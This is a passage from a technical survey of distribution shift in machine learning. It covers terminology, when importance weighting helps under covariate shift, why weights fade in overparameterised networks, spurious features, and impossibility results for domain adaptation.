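Terminology remained inconsistent after the book. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen other names for the general problem, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fractures between data", and complained that the inconsistency made it hard to search the literature. Even definitions of covariate shift contradicted each other. Most researchers required P(y|x) to stay the same, but David Cieslak and Nitesh Chawla, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper, had defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x).

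Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions, and built the causal direction into the definitions of the types. In their scheme, covariate shift occurs only in problems where x causes y, and prior probability shift only where y causes x. They also added concept shift, which the book had not included as a type:

- where x causes y, P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not;
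- where y causes x, P(x|y) changes and P(y) does not.

If a bank widens its definition of fraud, the same behaviour gets a different label, which is a concept shift where x causes y. Concept shift can also happen where y causes x, as when a new variant of a disease is as common as the old one but has different symptoms.

They set aside cases in which both factors change, calling them rarer and currently impossible to solve. The workshop's attendee had found such cases typical, and some of Storkey's types suggest that "impossible" is too strong. Inflation, for example, changes both P(x) and P(y|x) in the lender's data, yet a price index can correct for it. Whether a shift can be corrected depends on both how many factors it changes and what the researcher knows about its cause.

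This scheme reclassifies sample selection bias from a type of shift to a cause of shift, alongside non-stationary environments, which change over time or between places. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave the name "missing at random-class" to selection on y alone, which had no standard name in Zadrozny's scheme. Spammers and other adversaries, who keep changing their behaviour to defeat the current classifier, can cause any type of shift.

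Separating causes from types also shows that covariate shift is broader than selection on x. When a model is trained on adults and children and used only on adults, the change may be a covariate shift, but the training data cannot be a selected sample of the test population, because that population contains no children.

The paper's conclusion mistakenly defines prior probability shift by an unchanged P(y|x), while the formal definition in the body requires an unchanged P(x|y).

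Covariate shift got its own 280-page textbook in March 2012, when MIT Press published *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments: Introduction to Covariate Shift Adaptation* by Sugiyama, an editor of the 2009 book, and Motoaki Kawanabe. Its topics are close to those in the 2009 book's part on algorithms: weighted learning, model selection, estimating the weights and active learning. The applications include brain–computer interfaces, identifying speakers and predicting age from photographs of faces.

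### The terms in current use

Many of the older names are still in use alongside the recommended ones.

| What changes | Names |
|---|---|
| P(x, y) in any way | dataset shift, distribution shift |
| P(x), with P(y\|x) fixed | covariate shift, population drift, virtual concept drift |
| P(y), with P(x\|y) fixed | prior probability shift, label shift, target shift |
| P(y\|x) | concept shift, conditional shift, real concept drift |

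"Distribution shift" has largely replaced "dataset shift" as the general term. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, describes "dataset shift" as an occasional synonym, and Sugiyama's lecture slides also use "distribution shift". The older term is still used in medicine, for example in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, a study of hospital data. "Label shift" is now more common than "prior probability shift", but researchers still use the older name in work on quantification, the task of estimating how common each label is in a new dataset. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses it, for example.

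Researchers who study data streams have kept their own vocabulary. *CaDrift* (2026) divides concept drift into real drift, in which P(y|x) changes, and virtual drift, which is covariate shift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "concept drift" and "data drift", and notes that some authors use "dataset shift" for a change in the inputs alone.

Later work has made less use of Storkey's less familiar types. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* keeps source component shift but treats it as a cause of other shifts, such as when two studies admit patients under different criteria. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) borrows the style of Storkey's diagrams and adds a type of its own.

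Factorizable joint shift, another recent addition, combines the two best-known types. The ratio of the test to the training joint distribution is a product h(x) g(y), which gives covariate shift if g is constant and label shift if h is constant. Tasche shows that any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The combination is more realistic than either type alone but harder to correct, because unlabelled test inputs are not enough to determine both h and g.

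Papers that use the same names for types of shift still define them differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definition of each type covers only two of the four distributions P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x), and that the literature often leaves the other two unspecified. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines concept shift as any change in P(y|x). By that definition, the falling infection rate is a concept shift as well as a label shift, since it changes the chance that a patient with a fever is infected. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines label shift as any change in P(y), without requiring P(x|y) to stay the same. The smoking ban, which also lowered the rate of lung cancer, would then be both a label shift and a covariate shift.

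## When is weighting needed, and when does it make no difference?

By Shimodaira's theorem, importance weights improve a misspecified model when data are plentiful, but only add noise to a correct one. In the 2009 book on dataset shift, the contributors accepted this result, but some preferred to weight a simple model and others to replace it with one flexible enough to need no weights.

### The dispute in the 2009 book

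Amos Storkey favoured the flexible model. He argued that weighting a straight line towards the test inputs turns it into a local model, which fits the region where test cases are common and ignores the rest of the curve. An unweighted line has to fit the whole training range. Because the two lines are fitted to different regions, the lower test error of the weighted one is no reason to think that P(x) should influence a model of P(y|x). A chain of short line segments could follow the whole curve without weights, but the researcher would have to compute segments that no test case will use, so Storkey regarded the advantage of weighting as computational.

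Storkey's example of a model that ignores P(x) is the Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves and updates them as labelled points arrive. Adding an input without a label leaves the other predictions unchanged, and giving a labelled point less weight only makes the model's predictions less certain. Storkey made an exception for cases where a researcher knows the form of the relationship in the test region but the rest of the training data may come from unknown sources. It is then sensible to concentrate on the test region.

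Shimodaira agreed that a sufficiently complicated model would remove the problem, but thought such models were hard to find outside very simple applications. In reconstructing evolutionary trees, for example, researchers get new DNA data faster than they can improve their models, so the models are always badly misspecified. Many practitioners also want a model with a few parameters they can interpret.

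Masashi Sugiyama objected that researchers first have to find the right model. A very flexible model has high variance, so researchers with limited data need one that is complex enough but not too complex. To find it, they score several candidates, some of which will be misspecified and need to be rejected. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation and Akaike's criterion give biased scores to misspecified models. Sugiyama concluded that researchers need the weights even if they end up with a correct model.

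Experiments from 2006 support the premise of this argument. Fan and Davidson, in *ReverseTesting*, sorted the training sets of five standard datasets by their first input and removed the first quarter of the records. They then used ten-fold cross-validation to predict which of two classifiers would do better on the unaltered test set. Cross-validation was right in 17 of 30 comparisons, where random guessing would average 15, and its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Under a milder shift, between older and newer messages in online newsgroups, it ranked four classifiers correctly on five of six datasets.

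The same experiments are weaker evidence that weights are indispensable. Their training data lacked a whole range of an input's values, so the training and test inputs did not fully overlap and weighted cross-validation could not have fully corrected the scores. Fan and Davidson proposed a remedy that uses no weights. They label the test inputs with one fitted model, train a second model on those labels, and check how well the second model predicts the known labels in the training set. This method picked the best classifier 84% of the time, compared with roughly 40% to 68% for ordinary forms of cross-validation.

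Arthur Gretton, one of the developers of kernel mean matching, reported that in practice, with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, the differences between weighted and unweighted models were fairly small, and weighting did not always help. Gretton saw larger gains when researchers deliberately chose a simpler model than cross-validation suggested. They may do so because they want a model they can interpret, or because they have many inputs and few examples and don't trust cross-validation to choose well. Studies of brain scans often use linear classifiers for such reasons.

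### A checkerboard with four squares

An experiment in Matthias Hein's chapter separates the two situations clearly. Hein divided a square into four smaller ones with alternating labels and changed how often cases fell in each. The label depends only on position, so this is a pure covariate shift without noise.

| Square | Label | Training probability | Test probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
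| Upper left | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Upper right | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lower left | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Hein trained two support vector machines on 200 points, without weights, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The linear version, whose boundary is a straight line, misclassified 28.8% of cases from the training distribution and 72.4% of cases from the test distribution. The version with a Gaussian kernel, whose boundary can curve, misclassified 5.3% and 7.9%.

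The linear classifier did worse than random guessing on the test distribution because it had learned a rule suited to the two lower squares. A vertical line between them, with −1 on the left and 1 on the right, is wrong only in the upper squares, which contain 20% of training cases but 80% of test cases. Reversing the labels would reduce the test error to 20%, and the importance weights favour this reversed rule.

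A flexible classifier can fit each region almost separately, so it does not have to trade errors in one region against errors in another. Hein concluded that, with unlimited data, weighting neither helps nor harms such a classifier under covariate shift. With 200 training points, the Gaussian version still lost some accuracy, probably because only about 20 fell in the square that holds most test cases.

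Shai Ben-David, in the same book, objected that results about unlimited data have little bearing on real tasks. A very flexible classifier tends to overfit a finite sample, learning chance features of the sample along with the pattern. Performance guarantees for finite samples require a restricted set of candidate functions, and that restriction may exclude the true function. On this view, researchers cannot simply choose to avoid misspecification.

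Classification is more forgiving than the estimation of probabilities, because a classifier only has to predict the likelier label. Hein used this to show that a classifier can even survive some selection on the label. At an input x, let u be the chance that a positive case enters the sample and v the chance that a negative one does. The strength of the bias towards positive cases is

b(x) = (u − v) / (u + v)

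Selection on the label causes wrong predictions at inputs where the label is already uncertain. If most sampled cases at x are positive, positive is also the more likely label in the population as long as 2P(+ | x, s=1) − 1 exceeds b(x). Suppose positive cases are three times as likely as negative ones to enter the sample, so b(x) = 0.5. If 90% of the sampled cases at x are positive, the true share is 75%, and predicting positive is still correct. If 60% are positive, the true share is 33%, and predicting positive is wrong.

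### Local and global learners

Zadrozny tried to sort learning methods by their sensitivity to selection on x. A local learner's fitted model depends only on P(y|x) once the training sample is large enough. A global learner's fitted model also depends on P(x), so selection on x changes it however large the sample is. She classed logistic regression as local because it models P(y|x) directly. She classed naive Bayes as global. Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent within each class and multiplies their separate probabilities given the label.

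Zadrozny tested four methods on Adult, a dataset of census records, using training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to appear. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and random samples shrank as the samples grew. For naive Bayes, adding more of the biased data increased the error. A support vector machine improved with more data, but the gap did not close. Decision trees, which she had classed as global, performed surprisingly well on the biased samples.

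A year later, *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, which Zadrozny wrote with Fan, Davidson and colleagues, corrected the classification. The earlier version had assumed a correct model for the local learners and a misspecified one for the global learners. A learner is local if its family of models contains the true P(y|x) and global otherwise, so the category depends on the dataset as well as the method.

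| Learner | Zadrozny's category | When the category fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | local | the true P(y\|x) does not follow a logistic curve |
| Support vector machine that must classify every training example correctly | local | the classes overlap, so the method has no solution |
| Support vector machine that allows some errors | global | a boundary separates the classes perfectly |
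| Naive Bayes | global | the inputs really are independent given the label |
| Decision tree | global | selection depends only on inputs that are irrelevant to the label |

Fan and colleagues confirmed two of these exceptions on artificial data with 20 yes-or-no inputs. When one input determined the label and another determined selection, naive Bayes was just as accurate with a biased sample as with a random one. Decision trees were also unaffected when selection depended on an irrelevant input.

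Fan and colleagues' evidence that logistic regression can be global is weaker. They trained classifiers on older newsgroup messages, tested them on newer ones, and compared the errors with those from a random split. Logistic regression's error changed by at most half a percentage point on any of the six datasets, and it fell on four of them. The error of decision trees changed much more, rising from 10.5% to 20.3% on one dataset. Fan and colleagues also inferred that only P(x) had changed, because each label was as common in the newer messages as in the older ones. This does not follow, because P(y|x) can change while P(y) stays the same.

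### Flexible models that still need weights

Storkey's argument depends on the model containing the true P(y|x), and even a flexible model may not. A family of smooth curves, however large, does not contain a function that jumps. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, observed that most theory for flexible models had assumed that the model contains the true P(y|x). Several teams had shown that unweighted methods work well under that assumption. For example, nearest-neighbor classification can improve with more training data at the best possible rate without weights.

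Gogolashvili and colleagues used kernel ridge regression to study the case where the true function is missing from the model family. This method adds up kernel functions centred on the training inputs and penalises complicated results. Depending on the kernel, the family may contain only straight lines or a vast range of curves. They proved that, as the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the member of the family with the smallest average squared distance from the true function. This average is over the training distribution without weights, and over the test distribution with importance weights.

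If the family contains the true function, the weighted and unweighted fits both recover it. If not, they generally differ, as the two straight lines did in the three-point example. A more flexible family usually contains a function closer to the true one, so the difference tends to shrink as flexibility increases. This agrees with Storkey's practical advice, but it makes the need for weights a matter of degree.

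When a model does need weights, those weights may not have to depend on the whole input. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) weights examples by the density ratio of a summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the label. Its main theorem is that, under certain conditions, these weights give a strictly lower expected test risk than the usual weights once the sample is large enough, even if the model is misspecified.

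Weighting only by the inputs that affect the label reduces variance, because shifts in the other inputs make the usual weights more uneven without correcting any error. In the earlier example of ten shifted inputs, if only one affects the label, weighting by that input alone leaves an effective sample size of 78% of the actual sample, instead of 8%.

### Weights that fade during training

Deep neural networks are among the most flexible models in use. They often have more parameters than training examples and can usually fit every training label. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still affect such a model. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. They counted how many test images each network labelled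 as dogs.

The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded with each epoch, or pass through the data. After 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each weight before calculating the first figure, which favours higher agreement. Even so, 82% agreement would be surprising if weights as extreme as 256 to 1 had a lasting effect.

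The language model BERT behaved similarly when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. However, with the more extreme weights, the share of positive predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners typically train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so the weights would still have an effect in ordinary use.

The effect of the weights also depended on other training settings. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, but this effect disappeared without batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton found it perplexing that the strength of a correction for shift depends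 on a penalty that practitioners choose for other reasons.

These experiments used weights that depended on the class, so they are direct evidence about label shift but only indirect evidence about covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of the work and added three experiments with covariate shift. Weighting made little difference to test accuracy in any of the three, but the datasets may not have been suitable for testing its effect.

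### Why perfect fits cancel the weights

A straight line fitted to a nonlinear relationship must make errors somewhere, and the importance weights determine where. If a network fits every training example, there are no training errors left to distribute, so the weights can only affect how training reaches that fit.

Two training points are enough to show the mechanism. One has label 1 at x = 1 and the other has label −1 at x = −1. The model predicts the sign of ax + b, so its boundary lies at −b/a. Let w be the weight of the positive point. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual loss for classification once a point is safely on the correct side, the total is

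w exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

For any given a, the loss is lowest at b = ½ log w, which is 2.77 when w = 256. Increasing a makes both terms smaller, so gradient descent keeps increasing a without end, while b stays near 2.77. The boundary is at −0.28 when a = 10 and at −0.14 when a = 20, and it approaches 0, where it would lie without weights.

Convergence is very slow because *a* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising *a* from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10 did. The effect of the weights can therefore fade completely in theory and still matter after a few epochs in practice.

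Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent without weights approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent approaches the same boundary with any fixed positive weights. The weights change only the speed of training, which is fastest when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change its distance from the boundary.

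If the classes overlap so that no boundary the model can represent separates them, the parameters cannot keep growing in every direction. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights then permanently affect how the model fits the part of the data it cannot separate.

Weighting can also make no difference when the labels are numerical, though for a different reason. In a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the labels exactly. Weighted and unweighted training therefore end with the same parameters if both reach zero training error. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to very wide neural networks and also covers weights that change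 during training, including most methods that repeatedly increase the weight of the cases the model fits worst.

Zhai and colleagues note two limits to their theory. It relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear models during training, which may not be true of the networks people use. It also assumes that training continues for a very long time.

Storkey claimed that a correct model does not need weights. The theory of deep networks shows something different, that weights have no lasting effect on a model that fits its training data perfectly. Such a model can still be wrong between the training points, and if some labels are noisy, it reproduces the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that a model can need weights even when they have no lasting effect on it, using an example of label shift with two clusters of cases. Training with the usual loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier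 with or without weights, and when one class is rare enough in training, that classifier has an error of at least one eighth on balanced test data. A classifier that responds to the weights can have an error close to zero on the same data.

### Ways to restore the effect

L2 regularisation and early stopping both restore the effect of weighting by preventing a perfect fit. Zhai and colleagues proved that a weak penalty is not enough. If a very wide network with squared loss reaches a training loss below a small number ε despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted network by at most about √ε. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters under a weak penalty and different ones when the penalty was 100 times as strong, but under the stronger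 penalty the models no longer fitted the training data exactly.

Even if weighting has a lasting effect, it may not improve the model. Xu and colleagues warn that strong regularisation also changes how far the decision boundary lies from the training examples, which may worsen predictions on new data.

Wang and colleagues instead used a loss that falls more slowly than the exponential loss for well-classified points, such as 1/z, where z measures how far a point is on the correct side of the boundary. The exponential loss falls so quickly that a constant factor such as 256 soon becomes irrelevant. With the slower loss, the boundary in the two-point example settles at −0.73 under gradient descent instead of drifting back to 0. The positive point ends up about 6.3 times (the cube root of 256) as far from the boundary as the negative one.

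Because of the cube root, the usual importance weights are too weak for this loss. In their example of label shift, Wang and colleagues proved that weights close to the cube of the class imbalance give a low error. If one class is ten times as common as the other in training, the rare examples should get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. Weighting was originally justified because it makes the training loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and these larger weights no longer do that.

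They tested the new loss on photographs of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on portraits from a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues had used to study spurious features. They kept training each network after it reached perfect training accuracy. The weights had little effect with the usual loss, but with the new loss they improved accuracy on both datasets, and larger weights improved it further. The new weighted loss was up to 9% more accurate than the usual weighted loss. On the cats and dogs, a competing method for unbalanced classes was still 2% more accurate than the new loss when its settings were thoroughly tuned.

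Other remedies do not use weights. Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting or generating more examples, or starting from a network already trained on a large dataset, because the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. Removing examples can also work. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class clearly changed a network's predictions, while weighting the loss did not.

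Weights can also help decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with early stopping, keeping the version of each network with the highest weighted accuracy on held-out examples. This improved the results for both losses. The network has not fitted the held-out examples, so the weights keep their full effect on the score, however flexible the model. Sugiyama's argument for using weights in model selection therefore applies to deep networks too, even where weighting the training loss makes no difference.

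## Why does covariate shift say little about which features a model uses?

Importance weights correct for how often each input occurs. They can also change feature reliance, which is how much a fitted model's predictions depend on a given feature, but only under certain conditions. A simplified version of the cow and camel classifier illustrates these conditions.

Suppose the classifier receives two features of each photograph. The shape C is 0 for the outline of a cow and 1 for that of a camel, and the background B is 0 for grass and 1 for sand. The label y is 0 for a cow and 1 for a camel. The two shapes are equally common, and so are the two animals. In the training photographs, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. In the test photographs, half of the cows and half of the camels stand on sand, so the background is unrelated to the animal. The shape rule predicts y = C, and the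 background rule predicts y = B.

### A few cows on sand

Let the label always equal the shape, and let the background agree with it in 95% of the training photographs.

| Shape | Background | Label | Training probability | Test probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | grass | cow | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| cow | sand | cow | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10 |
| camel | grass | camel | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10 |
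| camel | sand | camel | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The label follows the shape in both distributions, so P(y|x) has not changed, and all four inputs occur in training, so overlap holds. This is an exact covariate shift, and weighting estimates the test error correctly. The background rule errs on 5% of the training photographs, and each of those errors has a weight of 10, so the weighted error is 50%, which is the rule's true error on the test photographs.

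With enough data, ordinary training would select the shape rule even without weights, because that rule makes no errors. The weights matter more if the model is misspecified. For example, the best shape detector in the model family might misclassify 10% of outlines, whatever the background. Without weights, the background rule has the lower error, 5% against 10%. With weights, its error rises to 50% while the shape detector's stays at 10%, so training selects the shape detector. Weighting can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but here it also shrinks the effective sample to 19% of the actual one, because 5% of the photographs carry half of the total weight.

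Researchers still use weights in this way. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) applies them to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It treats a spurious dependence between a model's inputs as a covariate shift and weights the training loss by the density ratio. The method's guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true answer. According to the paper, weighting alone will probably not be enough for data where standard networks can't do this.

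A model can lean on the background even when the shape alone would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the same four inputs, with features and labels coded as −1 and 1. Their classifier predicts the sign of aC + bB. The maximum-margin boundary ignores the background, so b should eventually become negligible next to a. With an exponential loss, however, the average loss is

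0.95 exp(−(a + b)) + 0.05 exp(−(a − b))

For any a, this is lowest at b = ½ log 19, about 1.47. As in the earlier example with two training points, a grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the influence of the background fades very slowly. The importance weights would make the two terms count equally and keep b at 0 from the first step.

Once a is larger than b, the classifier gets all four inputs right even though it relies on the background. That reliance can still cause errors on new inputs. If a is 3, a background 2.5 times as vivid as any in training contributes 3.7 to the score and outweighs the shape. Overlap fails in this case because no training photograph has such a background.

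Nagarajan and colleagues also identified a mechanism that can cause errors even within the range of the training data. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a linear classifier needed larger parameters to separate many images by shape than to separate a few. It can keep its parameters small by using the background for the many images where the background agrees with the label, and the shape for the few where it does not. Even the maximum-margin classifier then relies on the background. When they reversed the association between background and label in the test data, classifiers trained on a stronger association were less accurate. Weighting training examples by fixed amounts does not move the maximum-margin boundary, so it cannot remove this reliance.

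The Waterbirds benchmark, which places photographs of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water, is a similar case with realistic images. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that all four combinations occur in the data, with a different imbalance in training and test. The species determines the label, so the change is at least close to a covariate shift. Yet in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training on the 4,795 training images reached only 60% accuracy on the rare combinations. So when data are limited, a model can rely on a cue in a harmful way under covariate shift, even when all combinations of the two cues occur. A weighted error on held-out images would still reveal the problem.

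### No cows on sand

If the background matches the shape in every training photograph, only two of the four inputs occur, cows on grass and camels on sand, and both rules classify them perfectly. Each of these inputs has a weight of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The weight of a cow on sand would be 0.25 / 0, which is undefined. The average weight in training is 0.5 instead of 1 because the weighted loss covers only half of the test cases. This loss is zero for both rules, and no other weights would distinguish them. If the labels follow the shape, the background rule still misclassifies half of the test photographs.

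The training data do not determine P(y|x) for photographs in which shape and background disagree. Without noise, there are four possibilities for these photographs: the label follows the shape, the label follows the background, every animal is a cow, or every animal is a camel. All four are consistent with the training labels and with covariate shift. Averaged over the four, any rule that fits the training data has a test error of 25%. People favour the shape rule because they already know, from outside the data, that a cow on sand is still a cow.

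Unlabelled test photographs would at least reveal what the training data lacks, since half of them show combinations of animal and background that never occur in training. In this noise-free example, adding one labelled cow on sand and one labelled camel on grass would then be enough to determine the correct labelling rule.

### Blurred photographs

Suppose instead that the photographs are blurred, so that the visible shape matches the animal in only 80% of cases. The background matches the animal in 95% of training cases and 50% of test cases, and for a given animal it is independent of the shape. Among training photographs with a cow's shape on sand, the share that show camels is

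0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

In the test photographs the background carries no information, and the share is 0.20.

| Shape | Background | Weight | Chance of a camel, training | Chance of a camel, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | grass | 0.65 | 1% | 20% |
| cow | sand | 2.17 | 83% | 20% |
| camel | grass | 2.17 | 17% | 80% |
| camel | sand | 0.65 | 99% | 80% |

P(y|x) has changed at every input, so this is not a covariate shift, and weighting by the inputs makes matters worse.

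| Rule | Training error | Weighted training error | True test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| Background | 5% | 9% | 50% |

The weights give more influence to photographs in which the cues conflict, and in the training data the background usually matched the correct label for those photographs. A more flexible model would not help either, because the more accurately it learns the training P(y|x), the more closely its predictions follow the background.

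*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a well-known test with this structure, using real images of handwritten digits. Each digit was coloured red or green according to its label, but the colour was wrong for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. The best rule based on the digit alone is right 75% of the time. If the two training sets are equally large, an image whose colour points to label 1 and whose digit points to label 0 has a 65% chance of label 1 in training and a 4% chance in the test set.

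The same selection process can produce both the sharp and the blurred training photographs. It keeps every photograph from the test population in which the background matches the animal and one in 19 of the others, so the background matches in 95% of the sample. If the photographs are sharp, the shape reveals the animal, so selection depends on x alone and the result is a covariate shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses this kind of selection to build a version of the coloured digits in which P(y|x) stays fixed. If the photographs are blurred, selection depends on the animal in a way that x does not capture. Zadrozny saw no hope of learning the right mapping in this case without further information.

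A feature can therefore be spurious whether or not the covariate shift assumption holds. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature spurious if its distribution for a given label differs between training and test, and core if that distribution stays the same. By this definition, the background is spurious in all three sets of photographs, although the covariate shift assumption fails only for the blurred ones.

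Unlabelled test inputs cannot show which feature has become unreliable. In the blurred photographs, the shape and background cues agree 77% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test set. The same drop would occur if the background still matched the animal in 95% of cases and the shape had become useless. A researcher should drop the background in the first case and rely on it in the second. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulated pairs of shifts that changed the inputs in the same way, by adding noise to one variable or to another. Predictions were better with a certain feature after one shift and better without it after a large shift of the other kind.

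Relying on a spurious feature does most of its harm where training and test inputs don't overlap or where P(y|x) changes, and the theory of covariate shift assumes away both cases.

### Ben-David's objection

At the 2006 workshop, Shai Ben-David called the assumption of a constant P(y|x) vacuous. In the closing comments of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Ben-David qualified this, calling the assumption "practically vacuous" unless researchers also restrict the functions that could have produced the labels. Emails and photographs vary so much that the same input will rarely occur in both the training and the test sample. If no input does, the data cannot contradict the assumption, even if every training label is 1 and every test label is 0.

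Ben-David's remedy is an explicit restriction, for example that some linear function approximates the labels well. Labels at the training inputs then give some information about labels elsewhere, but how much depends on how the training inputs vary. If the training data contains no cows on sand, the function y = aC + (1 − a)B fits it for every value of a, so the restriction to linear functions still does not determine whether the model uses shape or background.

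*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) formalizes this objection for learning methods that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. One example uses closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the training distribution and have label 0, and the even-numbered points form the test distribution and have label 1. P(y|x) does not change, because no point belongs to both sets. The two sets are spread almost identically along the line, and a simple threshold can classify either one perfectly, but the best rule for the training points gets almost every test point wrong.

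The training and test inputs in this example do not overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix. Giving each test point a very small probability in training would satisfy the overlap condition, but a training sample of realistic size would still almost never include a test point.

In another pair of examples, weighting succeeds and then fails with the same training data. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The test inputs all lie above 0.9. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of training cases and every test case whose label is 1. With weights, only the training examples above 0.9 count, so the threshold moves to 1. This reduces the test error from 100% to zero if the test labels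 are all 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0.

The learner receives the same labelled examples and the same unlabelled inputs in both tasks, so the data cannot determine whether it should weight the examples. In the task where weighting fails, P(y|x) differs between training and test. Ben-David and colleagues remove this difference by alternating training and test points above 0.9, as in their first example, so that both tasks satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

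Their theorems concern three assumptions:

- the training and test inputs have similar distributions, as far as the family of models can distinguish them;
- one model in the family has a low error on both distributions;
- P(y|x) is the same in both.

Earlier work had shown that learning can succeed when the training and test inputs have similar distributions and some classifier in the hypothesis class has low error on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. If one is missing, then for any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a task that satisfies the other assumption and covariate shift, but on which the method has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. They conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting.

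These are worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues accept that learning from one distribution and predicting on another clearly works in practice, and real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring points. Success therefore depends on some further regularity, such as similar inputs having similar labels. But a photograph of a cow on sand resembles photographs of cows on grass in its animal and photographs of camels on sand in its background, and the regularity assumption does not determine which resemblance matters.

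In a later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels.

### Overlap with many features

Overlap is easy to satisfy with two cues and much harder with thousands of features. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows this for studies that compare treated with untreated people. The mathematics is the same when the two groups are training and test inputs. If we pool equal numbers of both, we can define e(x) as the probability that an input x came from the test set. Strict overlap requires e(x) to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above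 zero. With η = 0.1, every importance weight lies between 1/9 and 9.

D'Amour and colleagues proved that strict overlap limits how far the two groups can differ on average. For p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the group means is at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would be hard to notice in any one feature, but if every feature differs by that much, strict overlap with η = 0.1 is impossible with more than about 700 features. Weighting needs only an upper bound on the weights, because inputs that are rare in the test distribution cause no problems, but this hardly loosens the limit, which rises from 0.27 to 0.28 for 100 features.

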